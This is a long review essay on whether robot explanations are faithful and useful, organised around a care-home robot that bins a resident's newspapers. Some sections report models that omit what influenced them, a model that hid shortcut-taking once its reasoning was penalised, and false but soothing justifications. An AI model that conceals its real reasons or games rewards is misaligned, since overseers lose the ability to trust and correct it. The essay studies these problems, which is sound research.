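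The method works well when the listener lacks a fact. If the father wonders why the robot is taking a long route to the kitchen, it can tell him the corridor is blocked. The method works badly when he disagrees about a value. According to *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019), the robot assumes its own model is correct and in effect asks the person to change theirs. For the newspapers, the shortest correction would be "Your newspapers are junk." If he accepted this, the plan would make perfect sense to him, so the correction is a complete explanation by the formal definition.

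The original method also requires the robot to know what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this requirement and lets the person correct the robot. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records to determine whether the robot doesn't know the object, can't see it, has never learned the action, or is waiting for some condition. If the robot replies that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the system changes its record.

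Besch and colleagues tested this on 40 episodes, running each three times. The system correctly explained every case in which the robot hadn't located an object, and 78.8% of those in which a condition was missing. Its suggestions for fixing a problem were right 78.1% of the time. Many of the errors came from names, such as "ikea_bagganas", a kitchen cabinet listed in the robot's records under its product name, which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of odd names, accuracy for missing conditions rose to 92.4%. So even a system with explicit records can give a wrong explanation if the language model misunderstands a label.

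The father needs to be able to correct the record, so that he can say "They aren't junk" before the arm moves. But this system serves one user, who can see whether the drawer is open. In the care home, the daughter could change the label back a minute later, and no one could tell who was right by looking at the newspapers, so the home would still have to decide whose correction counts.

### An ontology with a language model on top

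Explicit records can also produce explanations that are accurate but too long. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) keep the facts in an ontology and use a language model only to reword them.

In one study, a robot and a human worker inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives, and the robot left any case it was unsure about for the worker. The researchers recorded 18 runs and measured how long each took, how many inspections it involved and how often the robot was unsure. For each measure, they found the narrowest range containing at least 68% of the runs and called values inside it typical. A run was typical only if all three of its values were. The researchers then used logical rules to work out which runs took less time, involved fewer inspections or left the robot unsure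 less often than others. An existing algorithm turned the stored facts into a text comparing each pair of runs, at three levels of detail.

A language model with 20 billion parameters then rewrote these 153 comparisons, with instructions to make each text shorter and easier to read without changing its meaning. The table shows the average results. The readability score is higher for texts with shorter words and sentences, which it treats as easier to read.

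| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

The most detailed text would take about 12 minutes to read aloud at a normal speaking pace before rewriting and under a minute afterwards. When the researchers asked for an even shorter version, the model cut the medium and high levels by roughly another half. One rewrite failed badly, producing 941 words that were harder to read than the original.

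The shortened explanations are much briefer, but the evidence that they kept their meaning is weak. The similarity score compares how often each word appears in the two texts and ignores word order. If the model had swapped the two plans and written that Plan Y was cheaper than Plan X, the score would have been just as high. A better test would check each statement in the short version against the ontology, which should be feasible because the facts are stored separately. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues haven't yet tested the explanations on users. Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to generate, and the father may have only a few seconds before he loses his first stack.

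In a care home, a robot could use the label "typical" before it acts. If it has never thrown out three stacks of paper from one room, it could treat the plan as atypical and ask first. But "typical" means only that something happens often. If the robot threw out a resident's newspapers every Friday, doing so would soon count as typical, and the language model's plain-English explanation would describe it as typical.

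## Can the explanations of robots run by learned models be believed?

When the father asks why the robot put his newspapers in the bin, the answer usually involves a learned model that labelled them "junk" or "clutter" before any written rule applied. Such a model can produce reasons in fluent English, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with what the arm did. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether robots' stated reasons match the causes of their actions.

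### How a current robot gets from a command to a movement

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest robot system, which divides the work between two models. An "embodied reasoning" model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to the user, observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. A vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2, turns each step into body movements. In one example, a humanoid cleans up a cluttered room, which is close to what the daughter asked for.

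*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that the reasoning model can use the action model as a tool, much as it might use a search engine. In the care home, the reasoning model might receive the request "Clear the junk out of Dad's room", decide what counts as junk, and instruct the action model to put the newspapers in the recycling bin. The care home could log the instruction to the action model. This arrangement is better than a single network that turns camera images directly into movement, because at least part of the decision exists in words. The action model may reason in words too. Google DeepMind (2025) said that an earlier action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, "thinks before taking action and shows its process".

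ER 2 can also plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one. This removes awkward pauses, but the daughter could have used those pauses to read the plan.

A care home might not be allowed to use this model. Its official description, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), rules out safety-critical work such as healthcare, as well as other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage.

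An explanation of what such a robot did can come from text the model wrote before acting, an account a model wrote afterwards, or researchers' analysis of the activity inside the network.

### Text written before the action

A language model generates one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on everything before it. If a robot's model generates "The newspapers are clutter, so put them in the bin" before it produces a movement, that sentence becomes part of the input from which it calculates the movement. The sentence can therefore influence the movement, but so can the camera images and the daughter's command, and the movement may depend on those alone.

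*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a robot's actions depend on the text of its command and its written reasoning. The researchers used DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a short piece of reasoning before each batch of ten movements. It carried out ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove. All the tasks share one scene, so the robot can't tell from the picture which one to do. The researchers swapped the names of objects in the command, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials of each combination.

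| Command | Written reasoning | Success rate compared with untouched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 20.8 points lower |
| Names the wrong object | Written by the model from that command | 85.8 points lower |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

When the command was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 points, so the text did affect the arm. But the robot also followed the command directly. Success could not have fallen as far as it did unless the unaltered runs succeeded at least 85.8% of the time, so when only the reasoning was wrong, the robot must still have done what it was told in at least 65% of trials. Anyone reading its reasoning in those trials would have expected it to handle a different object. The arm can therefore act against the text, but because the researchers planted these errors, the figure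 doesn't measure how often a robot's own reasoning misleads people.

Other models depend on their reasoning far more. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA, which received reasoning about one task and a command to do another. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the commanded task in none. A care home therefore can't assume that a result for one robot holds for another. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a robot's written plan and what its movements bring about.

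Text that the model writes before the robot acts could show people, while they can still object, that it has labelled the newspapers "clutter" and plans to put them in the bin. People may also be able to correct that text. In an earlier experiment that Trinh and colleagues describe, rewriting a robot's reasoning in line with human feedback raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. The daughter could in principle change "bin" to "cupboard". But the text won't show which other readings of the instruction the robot considered unless the model compared them in writing.

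### An account composed afterwards

A robot can also answer "Why did you take my papers?" by having a language model generate an explanation from the log or a video. If the log contains the label "clutter", the explanation can cite it. Otherwise the explanation is a guess, much like an onlooker's, and may sound just as confident.

Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, trained a single model to produce a description of the robot's next step and the movement itself. The model has about 3 billion parameters and learned from recordings of a robot arm pushing objects around a board, with almost 400,000 captions. One version wrote the description first, and another generated the movement first. In the movement-first version, the description can't have influenced the movement it accompanies, so it is a narration of a movement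 the model had already generated, even though the model writes it before the arm moves.

The order made little difference to the quality of the descriptions. On one measure of word overlap with the original captions, they scored 0.52 when the movement came first and 0.51 when the description came first. On another, they scored 0.13 and 0.15. A description that played no part in choosing the movement read about as well as one that could have, so the father couldn't tell from the wording which kind he was getting.

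Writing a description sometimes improved the model's movements. After extra training on questions about robot videos, the model scored 0.16 for matching the direction of the expert's movements when it also wrote a description, and 0.01 when it didn't. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity, so even the better movements hardly resembled the expert's. The researchers compared the movements with recordings and didn't run them on a robot. They also warn that a description isn't guaranteed to match the movement.

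The captions describe what the arm is doing but not why. A robot trained on them might say "I'm putting the newspapers in the bin", which is useful if someone hears it in time to intervene, but it would have learned nothing about giving reasons.

A model that describes a robot's actions can also be wrong about what happened. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2, given video of a task, was right 57.4% of the time about which fifth of the task the robot had reached. Competing models did worse, and guessing would be right about 20% of the time. ER 2 was much better at finding the moment when something important happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of about a second. It could probably tell the father when his newspapers went into the bin, but that wouldn't help it explain the decision to put them there.

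### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it runs, instead of relying on what it writes. Most of this work concerns text models. Pafla and colleagues discuss a study in which researchers at Anthropic built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5, a language model. The substitute breaks the model's activity into "features" that roughly correspond to concepts. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas and to naming a capital became active before it answered "Austin". The researchers then altered features to check whether the answer depended on them.

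The method produced a readable diagram for only about 35% of prompts. It worked poorly on long prompts and long chains of reasoning, it left some activity unexplained, and people had to group related features by hand. A robot that watches continuous video while it plans would probably be harder to examine.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from robots in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They found patterns of activity in two robot models that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening these patterns changed how a robot moved, both in simulation and on a real arm, which shows that the patterns help to cause the movement. Anyone can see whether an arm has sped up, but a pattern for "junk" would be harder to check because what counts as junk is a judgement.

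Researchers applying the method to the newspapers would look for a feature that is active for used tissues, empty cartons and old newspapers. If they suppressed it and the arm then left the newspapers alone, they would have good evidence that the feature contributed to the decision, whatever the robot had written. They might still misname the feature, because, as Pafla and colleagues warn, people can impose their own categories on a network and mistake them for a discovery about it. A feature that researchers call "junk" might actually respond to paper in untidy piles. They could check by showing the robot a neat stack of old newspapers and an untidy pile of new letters, but they could not test every object.

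### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. A planner that uses temporal logic calculates how often each option breaks its rules, but a language model receives the constitution only as more text. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write the rules. The models added hazards to photographs of ordinary rooms, proposed good and bad instructions for each scene, and drafted rules against the bad ones. A further process amended the rules to add nuance.

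The same paper introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark for "semantic safety", which covers common-sense precautions such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. A typical question is whether an instruction is undesirable in a particular scene, and the score is how often the model agrees with human raters. The best score with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules. Amending one constitution raised the score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

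Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about what is desirable, and they reduce the problem by having raters vote. Voting is sensible for questions about hot stoves, where a dissenting rater has probably missed something. But a vote on the father's newspapers would record what most people think of old newspapers, and it would probably go against him. The researchers don't recommend one constitution for everyone, so a care home could add a rule about residents' belongings.

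The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, is closer to physical safety. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based many of its scenarios on American hospital injury reports. They tested the leading models of September 2025:

- **Recognising the likely injury in a written scene:** the three leading models averaged 92.3%.
- **Judging how an action would affect the risk:** the best models scored about 74%.
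- **Respecting the robot's physical limits when pointing at objects in a picture:** models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

These models are now old. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a reasoning model can control a robot safely. Google DeepMind's *Evals* says it checks whether the model refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops in an emergency, keeps infeasible tasks from the action model, and asks people for help when instructions are ambiguous. Asking for help would have saved the newspapers. But a robot can score well by asking at the right times even if it gives false reasons for asking.

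A model can choose the approved action and cite a rule for it even if the rule did not affect the choice. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro answers that this violates the constitution, explains that a lit stove is a fire hazard, and cites rule 2. A robot that refused because of a stored rule could give the same answer. But the model had almost certainly learned about unattended stoves in training, and might have objected without rule 2. Comparing scores with and without a constitution shows that the rules change answers on average, but not whether rule 2 changed this one. To find that out, the researchers would have to delete rule 2 and any other rule about fire, then ask again.

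A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. Jindal and colleagues told a model not to touch anything hot from friction and asked it to point to items it could safely handle. It wrote that it must avoid the smoking part of a rope, then pointed to that part.

They then trained the model on 200 examples whose reasoning followed a template: list the objects, mark whether each one meets the constraint, and point to those that do. The trained model broke fewer constraints than any of the leading models, and its reasoning was half as long. This is a real gain in safety, but the reasoning looks like a careful check against the rule partly because the researchers supplied the format. In the published example, the trained model seems to have listed the coiled rope twice, once as forbidden and once as allowed.

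### Testing whether the stated reason was the real one

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the action. To test this, researchers can change the fact it cites, as Winikoff and colleagues suggest, or the written reason itself, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict version for self-driving cars. For a single piece of reasoning, it comes to this:

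P(a | do(z = z′), o) = P(a | z′)

Here, a is the action, o is what the robot observes, and z is its written reasoning. The term do(z = z′) means that researchers have replaced the reasoning with a different text, z′. The equation holds if the observations affect the action only through the reasoning. If it holds and researchers change "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the car will turn right, even if the road ahead suggests going straight.

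This requirement is too strict for a robot arm, which needs images to pick up a stack of newspapers. A fairer requirement is that the reasoning determines which objects the robot takes and where it puts them, while the images guide its grip.

Suppose the care-home robot writes, "These newspapers are old and nobody has moved them for two weeks, so they are junk." Staff could fill a spare room with newspapers that nobody wants and repeat the daughter's command. Learned models don't always act the same way twice, so they would need to run each version several times. The results below are invented:

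| What the staff change | Times the robot bins the newspapers | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 20 | |
| The newspapers are today's, and someone has just moved them | 17 of 20 | Age and disuse made little difference |
| The command is "Tidy Dad's room" | 4 of 20 | The daughter's wording mattered, though the robot didn't mention it |
| The written reasoning says "He still reads these, so leave them" | 16 of 20 | The arm depended little on the written reasoning |
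| The bin is a different colour | 18 of 20 | An irrelevant change had no effect |

The newspapers were old and nobody had moved them, so every fact in the robot's explanation was true, but the explanation would still be unfaithful. The father might conclude that moving his newspapers every few days would protect them, and he would lose them anyway.

The staff should also change the newspapers' age and the daughter's wording together, in case either alone would have been enough. Even then, they can discover only the influences they think to vary, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the manufacturer updated the model.

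Foutter and colleagues developed a check for training that needs fewer resources. A second model, called Pinocchio, judges whether an explanation's description fits the scene, its justification fits the description, its decision fits the justification, and the robot's movement fits both the decision and the justification. Rewarding a driving model for this consistency improved its faithfulness score by 18% over training it only to drive accurately, and by 4% over a leading method for matching reasoning to actions.

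The researchers point out that a consistent explanation can still be false, because a model could write one and calculate its movement in some other way. The robot's explanation about old newspapers would pass all of these checks. A better sign is that the trained model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model when they altered the scene itself. An example would be erasing a fallen tree that the model had given as its reason for changing lanes.

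The researchers also had an annotator compare a model's reasoning in 200 driving scenes before and after further training for accurate driving. The driving often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers consider the evidence on the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, but the result is a reason not to treat good performance as evidence of honest reasoning.

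### What text models leave out

The best-known evidence that models omit what influenced them comes from text models, not robots. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the daughter's word "junk" could work like one of these hints, suggesting an answer that the robot then supports with other reasons.

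Training can make a model's explanations less believable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but this didn't mean that it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

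This result also comes from a general-purpose model, so the same figures may not apply to robots. But the two kinds of model are closely related, since Google DeepMind built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A manufacturer might penalise the word "clutter" because it upsets families. The robot could then learn to avoid the word but still throw out the same things, and the father would lose his best clue about why it throws them out.

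The result is also a reason for caution about methods like Pinocchio, which reward reasoning for looking consistent. This makes Foutter and colleagues' tests with altered scenes important, because they measure what the car does as well as what the model writes.

### Is the explanation inside the model at all?

Pafla and colleagues think that much of this research is misdirected and that people come to understand a system by using it. They reserve the word "explainability" for systems that people can probe, check and repair.

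They imagine a clinic where patients wait with numbered tickets. The screen calls 7 and 9, then jumps to 31, 27 and 44. An AI assistant explains on the screen that serious cases come first and lists the factors it used, but people keep arguing. Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that ticket 10 will follow. She points to a banner that will show whenever emergencies are taking priority. Everyone sits down again. The assistant's reasons may have been accurate, but nobody could tell from them what would happen next or what to do.

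Pafla and colleagues consider the reply that the assistant only lacked information. With a camera in the waiting room and news of the accident, it could have made the same announcement. They agree that this might work, but say it would help only by making the assistant more of a participant in the situation.

A more serious problem is that the clerk's announcement would have calmed the room just as well if there had been no accident. Pafla and colleagues could answer that people must be able to hold the clinic to account, and that a lie would eventually be discovered. But it could be discovered only if there was a fact about why the screen called number 31, and that fact doesn't depend on how well the announcement worked. An accident investigator needs such facts, even if they do nothing to restore order.

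In practice, the two views support some of the same measures. Changing a fact and watching what the arm does tests whether the robot's explanation is faithful, and also lets people learn about the robot by using it. Pafla and colleagues accept that large models might become explainable if developers add plans or records that people can edit.

A care home could give the father stickers that mean "keep" and let him test them on newspapers he doesn't mind losing. If the robot left every marked stack alone, he would have a way to protect his collection without anyone looking inside the network, though he still wouldn't know why the robot took the first three stacks.

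## Do explanations help the people around the robot?

Even if the care home's robot gives its real reason for binning the newspapers, that reason is only useful if someone can do something with it. The father and daughter might use it to predict what the robot will do next time, correct it before it acts, contest what it did, or decide how far to trust it. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. For example, the father might learn which papers the robot will take and still have no way to stop it.

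Most experiments measure something easier, which is whether people say they understand or trust the robot.

### Predicting what the robot will do

The clearest evidence comes from people who watched a robot and tried to work out what it was doing. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) used a small tracked robot that searched a pen for humans. It switched between six "drives", such as roaming, avoiding obstacles and checking whether a heat source was a person. Some observers saw only the robot. Others also saw a live diagram that lit up the active drive, though nobody explained the diagram to them. Everyone then described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know who was in which group marked their answers out of six.

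Among 45 people who watched a video, the average score was 1.9 without the diagram and 3.4 with it. Among 55 adults who watched the real robot at a science centre, the average was 1.9 without the diagram and 3.5 with it. Both gains are large, at about 0.9 standard deviations. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers found a comparable improvement when a robot spoke its decisions aloud, which is useful where a screen is impractical.

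Even with the diagram, the average observer earned less than 60% of the marks. One person with a science or technology degree thought the robot might be mapping the area before throwing something into a bucket. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the video experiment, 68% of those without the diagram and 74% of those with it said they understood the robot's objective. This difference was not significant, even though the two groups' scores were far apart.

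Wortham and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the robot's next action, so their study is indirect evidence about prediction. Their robot also had a short, hand-written plan. If a similar diagram in the care home highlighted "clearing junk", the father would know what the robot was doing but not that his newspapers counted as junk.

### What the transparency questionnaire measures

Because people can misjudge their own understanding, the questions in a transparency questionnaire matter. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed theirs in three stages. They began with 64 statements, divided evenly among explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding", a sense of how the robot works as a whole. People rate each statement from 1 to 7.

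Next, 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot going to recharge its battery. The stories varied in how well the robot explained itself and how legible and predictable it was. The researchers looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They dropped statements that didn't clearly belong to any group and those that nearly duplicated others. This left 26 statements in three groups: ten on illegibility, seven on explainability and nine on predictability. Meta-understanding was no longer a separate group.

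How well the robot explained itself made the most difference to the overall score. It accounted for 18% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for predictability and 3% for legibility.

In the last stage, 901 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving either transparently or not, and responded to the statements in English, German or Italian. The transparent version scored two standard deviations higher, a very large difference, but the researchers had designed the two videos to differ. The three groups of statements fitted the English and Italian answers well and the German answers less well. Speakers of the three languages also seemed to use the scale differently, so a manufacturer shouldn't compare average scores from German and Italian care homes.

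The questionnaire is a good way to find out whether a robot confuses residents. But a typical statement is "The robot's next steps are clear to me", and nobody checks whether the person actually knows what the robot will do next. A care home could add a short test, such as showing residents five objects and asking which ones the robot would leave alone.

### Correcting it in time

*Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026) tested whether people benefit from hearing about a robot's progress when they can't see it. Thirty adults asked for water, crisps or fruit, which a mobile robot fetched from another room. Each person tried two conditions. In one, the robot reported nothing and retried by itself if something went wrong. In the other, a Pepper robot beside the person announced each stage, showed progress on its tablet, and asked for permission before a retry.

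| Measure | Silent robot | Robot with progress reports |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Self-rated reliability and control, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Share of the waiting time spent attending to the task | 16% | 85% |
| Time to get the request under way | 33 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Total time | 196 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Successful deliveries | 87% | 90% |

83% of participants preferred the reports, and the differences in total time and success were not statistically significant. But the researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught a mistake that the robot had missed. The person could approve a retry, which gives much less control than changing what the robot had understood. The reports, the tablet and the requests for permission were also tested together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

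The high level of attention could be a drawback in a care home. The daughter might be willing to watch the robot for three minutes, but a nurse looking after several residents has other work to do.

The reports named stages such as "searching", "grasping" and "delivering", which would all be accurate while the robot carried the newspapers to the bin. For the father to correct the robot, the report would have to name the object and its destination, as in "I'm taking these newspapers to the recycling." It should also be brief. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* recruited 85 people to judge a robot that folded and moved clothes. Short explanations in real time received the highest transparency score, followed by detailed explanations given when the robot changed its plan. This suggests using a few words for routine steps and more when the robot does something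 unexpected.

### Contesting what it did

After the robot has thrown out the newspapers, it can give the father a plain explanation or a justification, which appeals to a norm. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments in which a total of 3,596 people judged robots that had to break one norm to uphold another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than plain explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular action but still appreciate its general competence to make decisions.

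Other evidence is less favourable. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared five kinds of reason a robot might give for morally ambiguous behaviour: that it served the robot itself, that it served others, or that it was good, logical or normal. The kind of reason made no significant difference when people saw the robot on video, and had only small effects when they met it in person. In person, they held the robot less responsible for behaviour that affected people's liberty if it called that behaviour normal. These results may be compatible with the more favourable ones, perhaps because offering a moral reason at all matters more than which one the robot gives.

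If justifications do soften blame, they don't necessarily help the father. A false claim that the robot was keeping his room safe has the form of a justification, so these experiments suggest it might calm him more than the true explanation would. The care home might then never discover that its robot has no rule about residents' property.

The researchers would probably reply that they recommend justifications for robots that actually weigh norms against each other. That is fair, but a manufacturer that measures success by how few people stay angry has no reason to prefer true justifications to false ones.

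To contest the decision, the father would have to identify what went wrong, tell someone who can change it, and get a better result. None of these experiments measured whether people could do this.

Studies of "trust repair", or how a robot can win back trust after a mistake, have the same limitation. According to the review of earlier work in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), specific explanations restore trust better than generic acknowledgements, and adding an apology helps further. In one of the studies it covers, robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, which compares explanation with apology, denial, compensation and silence, describes earlier results on trust repair as mixed. The father would surely rather get his newspapers back than hear a good explanation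 of why they are gone.

### Trusting it only as far as it deserves

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) calls trust "justified" when the robot's actual abilities meet people's expectations and it gives them enough information to understand its behaviour. An explanation should therefore raise trust in a good robot and lower it in a bad one. Experiments that report only a rise in trust can't show that explanations do both.

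Suppose a care home tests three versions of its robot. Each announces a series of plans, some right and some wrong, and the staff can accept or stop each one. These figures are invented:

| What staff hear | Right plans they accept | Wrong plans they accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan only | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| The plan and a fluent reason | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| The plan, the reason and what the robot doesn't know | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

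The fluent reason produces the most trust, but it makes the staff worse at telling right plans from wrong ones. If a trial recorded only how often they accepted a plan, the worst version would score highest.

Some results suggest that this risk is serious. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that better explanations in the picture stories about the robot going to recharge raised people's moral trust in it as well as their trust in its performance. But explaining a trip to a charging station well doesn't show that a robot is honest or fair. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch studied the hidden risks and bad intentions that people imagine when someone makes them a suspiciously generous offer, such as a cookie that comes with two dollars. As their title indicates, plausible explanations make people less suspicious, though such explanations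 can still be false.

People can also trust a robot too much without any explanation. *The Development of Overtrust* describes an experiment in which a robot first showed people how it would guide them to an exit, and failed half the time. The researchers then filled the area with smoke and set off a fire alarm. People followed the robot even if they had seen it fail, and even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way. In earlier virtual trials, people had not followed a faulty robot, which is a reason for caution about experiments that use videos and pictures, including several of those above. The fire alarm experiment also suggests that telling people about a robot's limits may not be enough when they are under pressure.

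Trust can also change who feels responsible. *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability* argues that trusting a care robot amounts to handing over responsibility for a task. A nurse who hears a convincing reason may stop checking the bin, especially if she believes nobody could blame her for what the robot does.

### Fitting the explanation to the listener

Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, argue that robots built on large general-purpose models shouldn't explain themselves to everyone in the same way. They make four recommendations, and their examples include robots in care homes:

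- **Suit the form to the person and the task.** A child might get short sentences with pictures, while someone who can't see well would need speech.
- **Design explanations together with users.** Residents and staff would help decide when the robot explains itself, in how much detail, and what it may adapt.
- **Adapt in layers.** Training a model for each person may be impractical, so developers would start with broad groups and refine the explanations as more data becomes available.
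- **Prefer smaller, fairer datasets to ever larger ones.** Developers would collect them with groups that existing data tends to overlook.

These are reasonable proposals, but Doğan and colleagues didn't test them on users, and they describe their aim as setting an agenda. They also accept that better explanations alone can't solve problems such as the concentration of power in a few technology companies. The third recommendation is risky because a robot that starts by treating the father as a typical old man may talk down to him. Choosing the right groups is also hard. Kopecka, Such and Luck note in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* that it isn't simple to determine which user characteristics matter most when choosing an explanation.

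An explanation can also include a robot's mistaken guess about someone. In an example from Doğan and colleagues, a robot tells a person, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." If the person is autistic and simply avoids eye contact, the robot has misread them and presented its error as consideration.

A more serious danger is manipulation. The robot could tell the daughter that the room will look nice for the visitors, and tell her father that they will have somewhere to sit. Each statement might be true and please the person who hears it, but neither explains why the robot counted the newspapers as junk. Doğan and colleagues warn that a carefully tailored account can make a robot seem more competent than it is. They would limit explanations to what the robot can reliably justify and have it signal uncertainty clearly.

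A care home could also apply a simpler rule: the robot may change the words, length and medium of an explanation for different people, but not the reason. The manager could check this by reading the versions side by side. The father's version might be "I thought these were rubbish. I didn't ask you. They're in the blue bin." The manager's version could add the image label and the missing note in the care plan, but neither version should mention safety.

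The robot shouldn't share some facts with every listener, so it may have to leave out part of the reason, and it should say when it does. "The staff asked me to keep visits short, and I can't tell you why" is incomplete but honest. People seem to find concealment especially hard to excuse. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants offered the fewest justifications for "hidden state" deception, in which a robot conceals something about itself.

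The adaptation can itself reveal private information. If the robot speaks normally to the visitors and then turns to the father with very short sentences and picture cards, everyone in the room can guess that it has classified him as having dementia. Using short, plain sentences with everybody would be safer.

### People who can't use a spoken reason

The people who most need protection are often missing from the experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested only healthy adults, and Wortham and colleagues excluded from their results the children who visited the science centre. Papagni (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, considers people without technical knowledge the most vulnerable, because they are less able to understand or change what a robot does. A resident with dementia is even more vulnerable.

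If the father has dementia, he might understand the robot's reason but forget it by supper, then notice the empty corner and become upset again. Repeating the reason each time could make things worse. Doğan and colleagues likewise warn that an explanation may distract or distress someone, and that a minimal one, or one given only on request, is sometimes better. A grandchild may understand "I'm taking the papers away" but not what a care plan is. A visitor who walks in halfway through has missed the command and may not know that the newspapers matter.

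Four measures depend less on the father following a spoken argument:

| Measure | What it asks of the father | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Visible motion cues | To watch, and to guess where the arm is going | The reason, and anything that happens out of sight |
| A notice before the robot acts | To take in one short sentence and object in time | Any objection he thinks of later |
| A period in which staff can undo the action | Only that someone notices the loss | Actions that nobody can reverse |
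| An account given to a carer | Nothing | His own say, unless the carer asks him |

Motion cues are the most immediate form of explanation. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on how robots and virtual characters can make themselves understood, including through gaze and movement. A robot that looks at the newspapers and then at the bin before reaching for anything would give even a small child or a passing visitor some warning. But people can misread such cues. If the robot turns its head towards the newspapers, the father may think it is only looking at them.

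A notice works better if it comes with a pause and an easy way to object. The robot could hold up the first newspaper, say "Bin?", and wait for him to nod or shake his head. Dementia may make his answer unreliable, so silence or confusion should count as a no.

The undo period is the strongest protection for possessions, because it works even if the explanation is false or nobody listened to it. The robot could put everything except food waste and used tissues in a box with the father's name on it, and the staff could keep the box for two weeks. The boxes would take up storage space, and some residents would fill a lot of them. An undo period also wouldn't help with "keep the visitors away from him", so for commands like that the robot should ask staff before it turns anyone away.

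A carer can read a detailed account, remember it and change the robot's instructions, so she is the best audience for most of what the robot recorded. But the carer may also be the person who wanted the room cleared, so the daughter shouldn't be the only one told what happened to her father's newspapers. He should also hear a short version, unless it would distress him.

### Which purposes does the evidence support?

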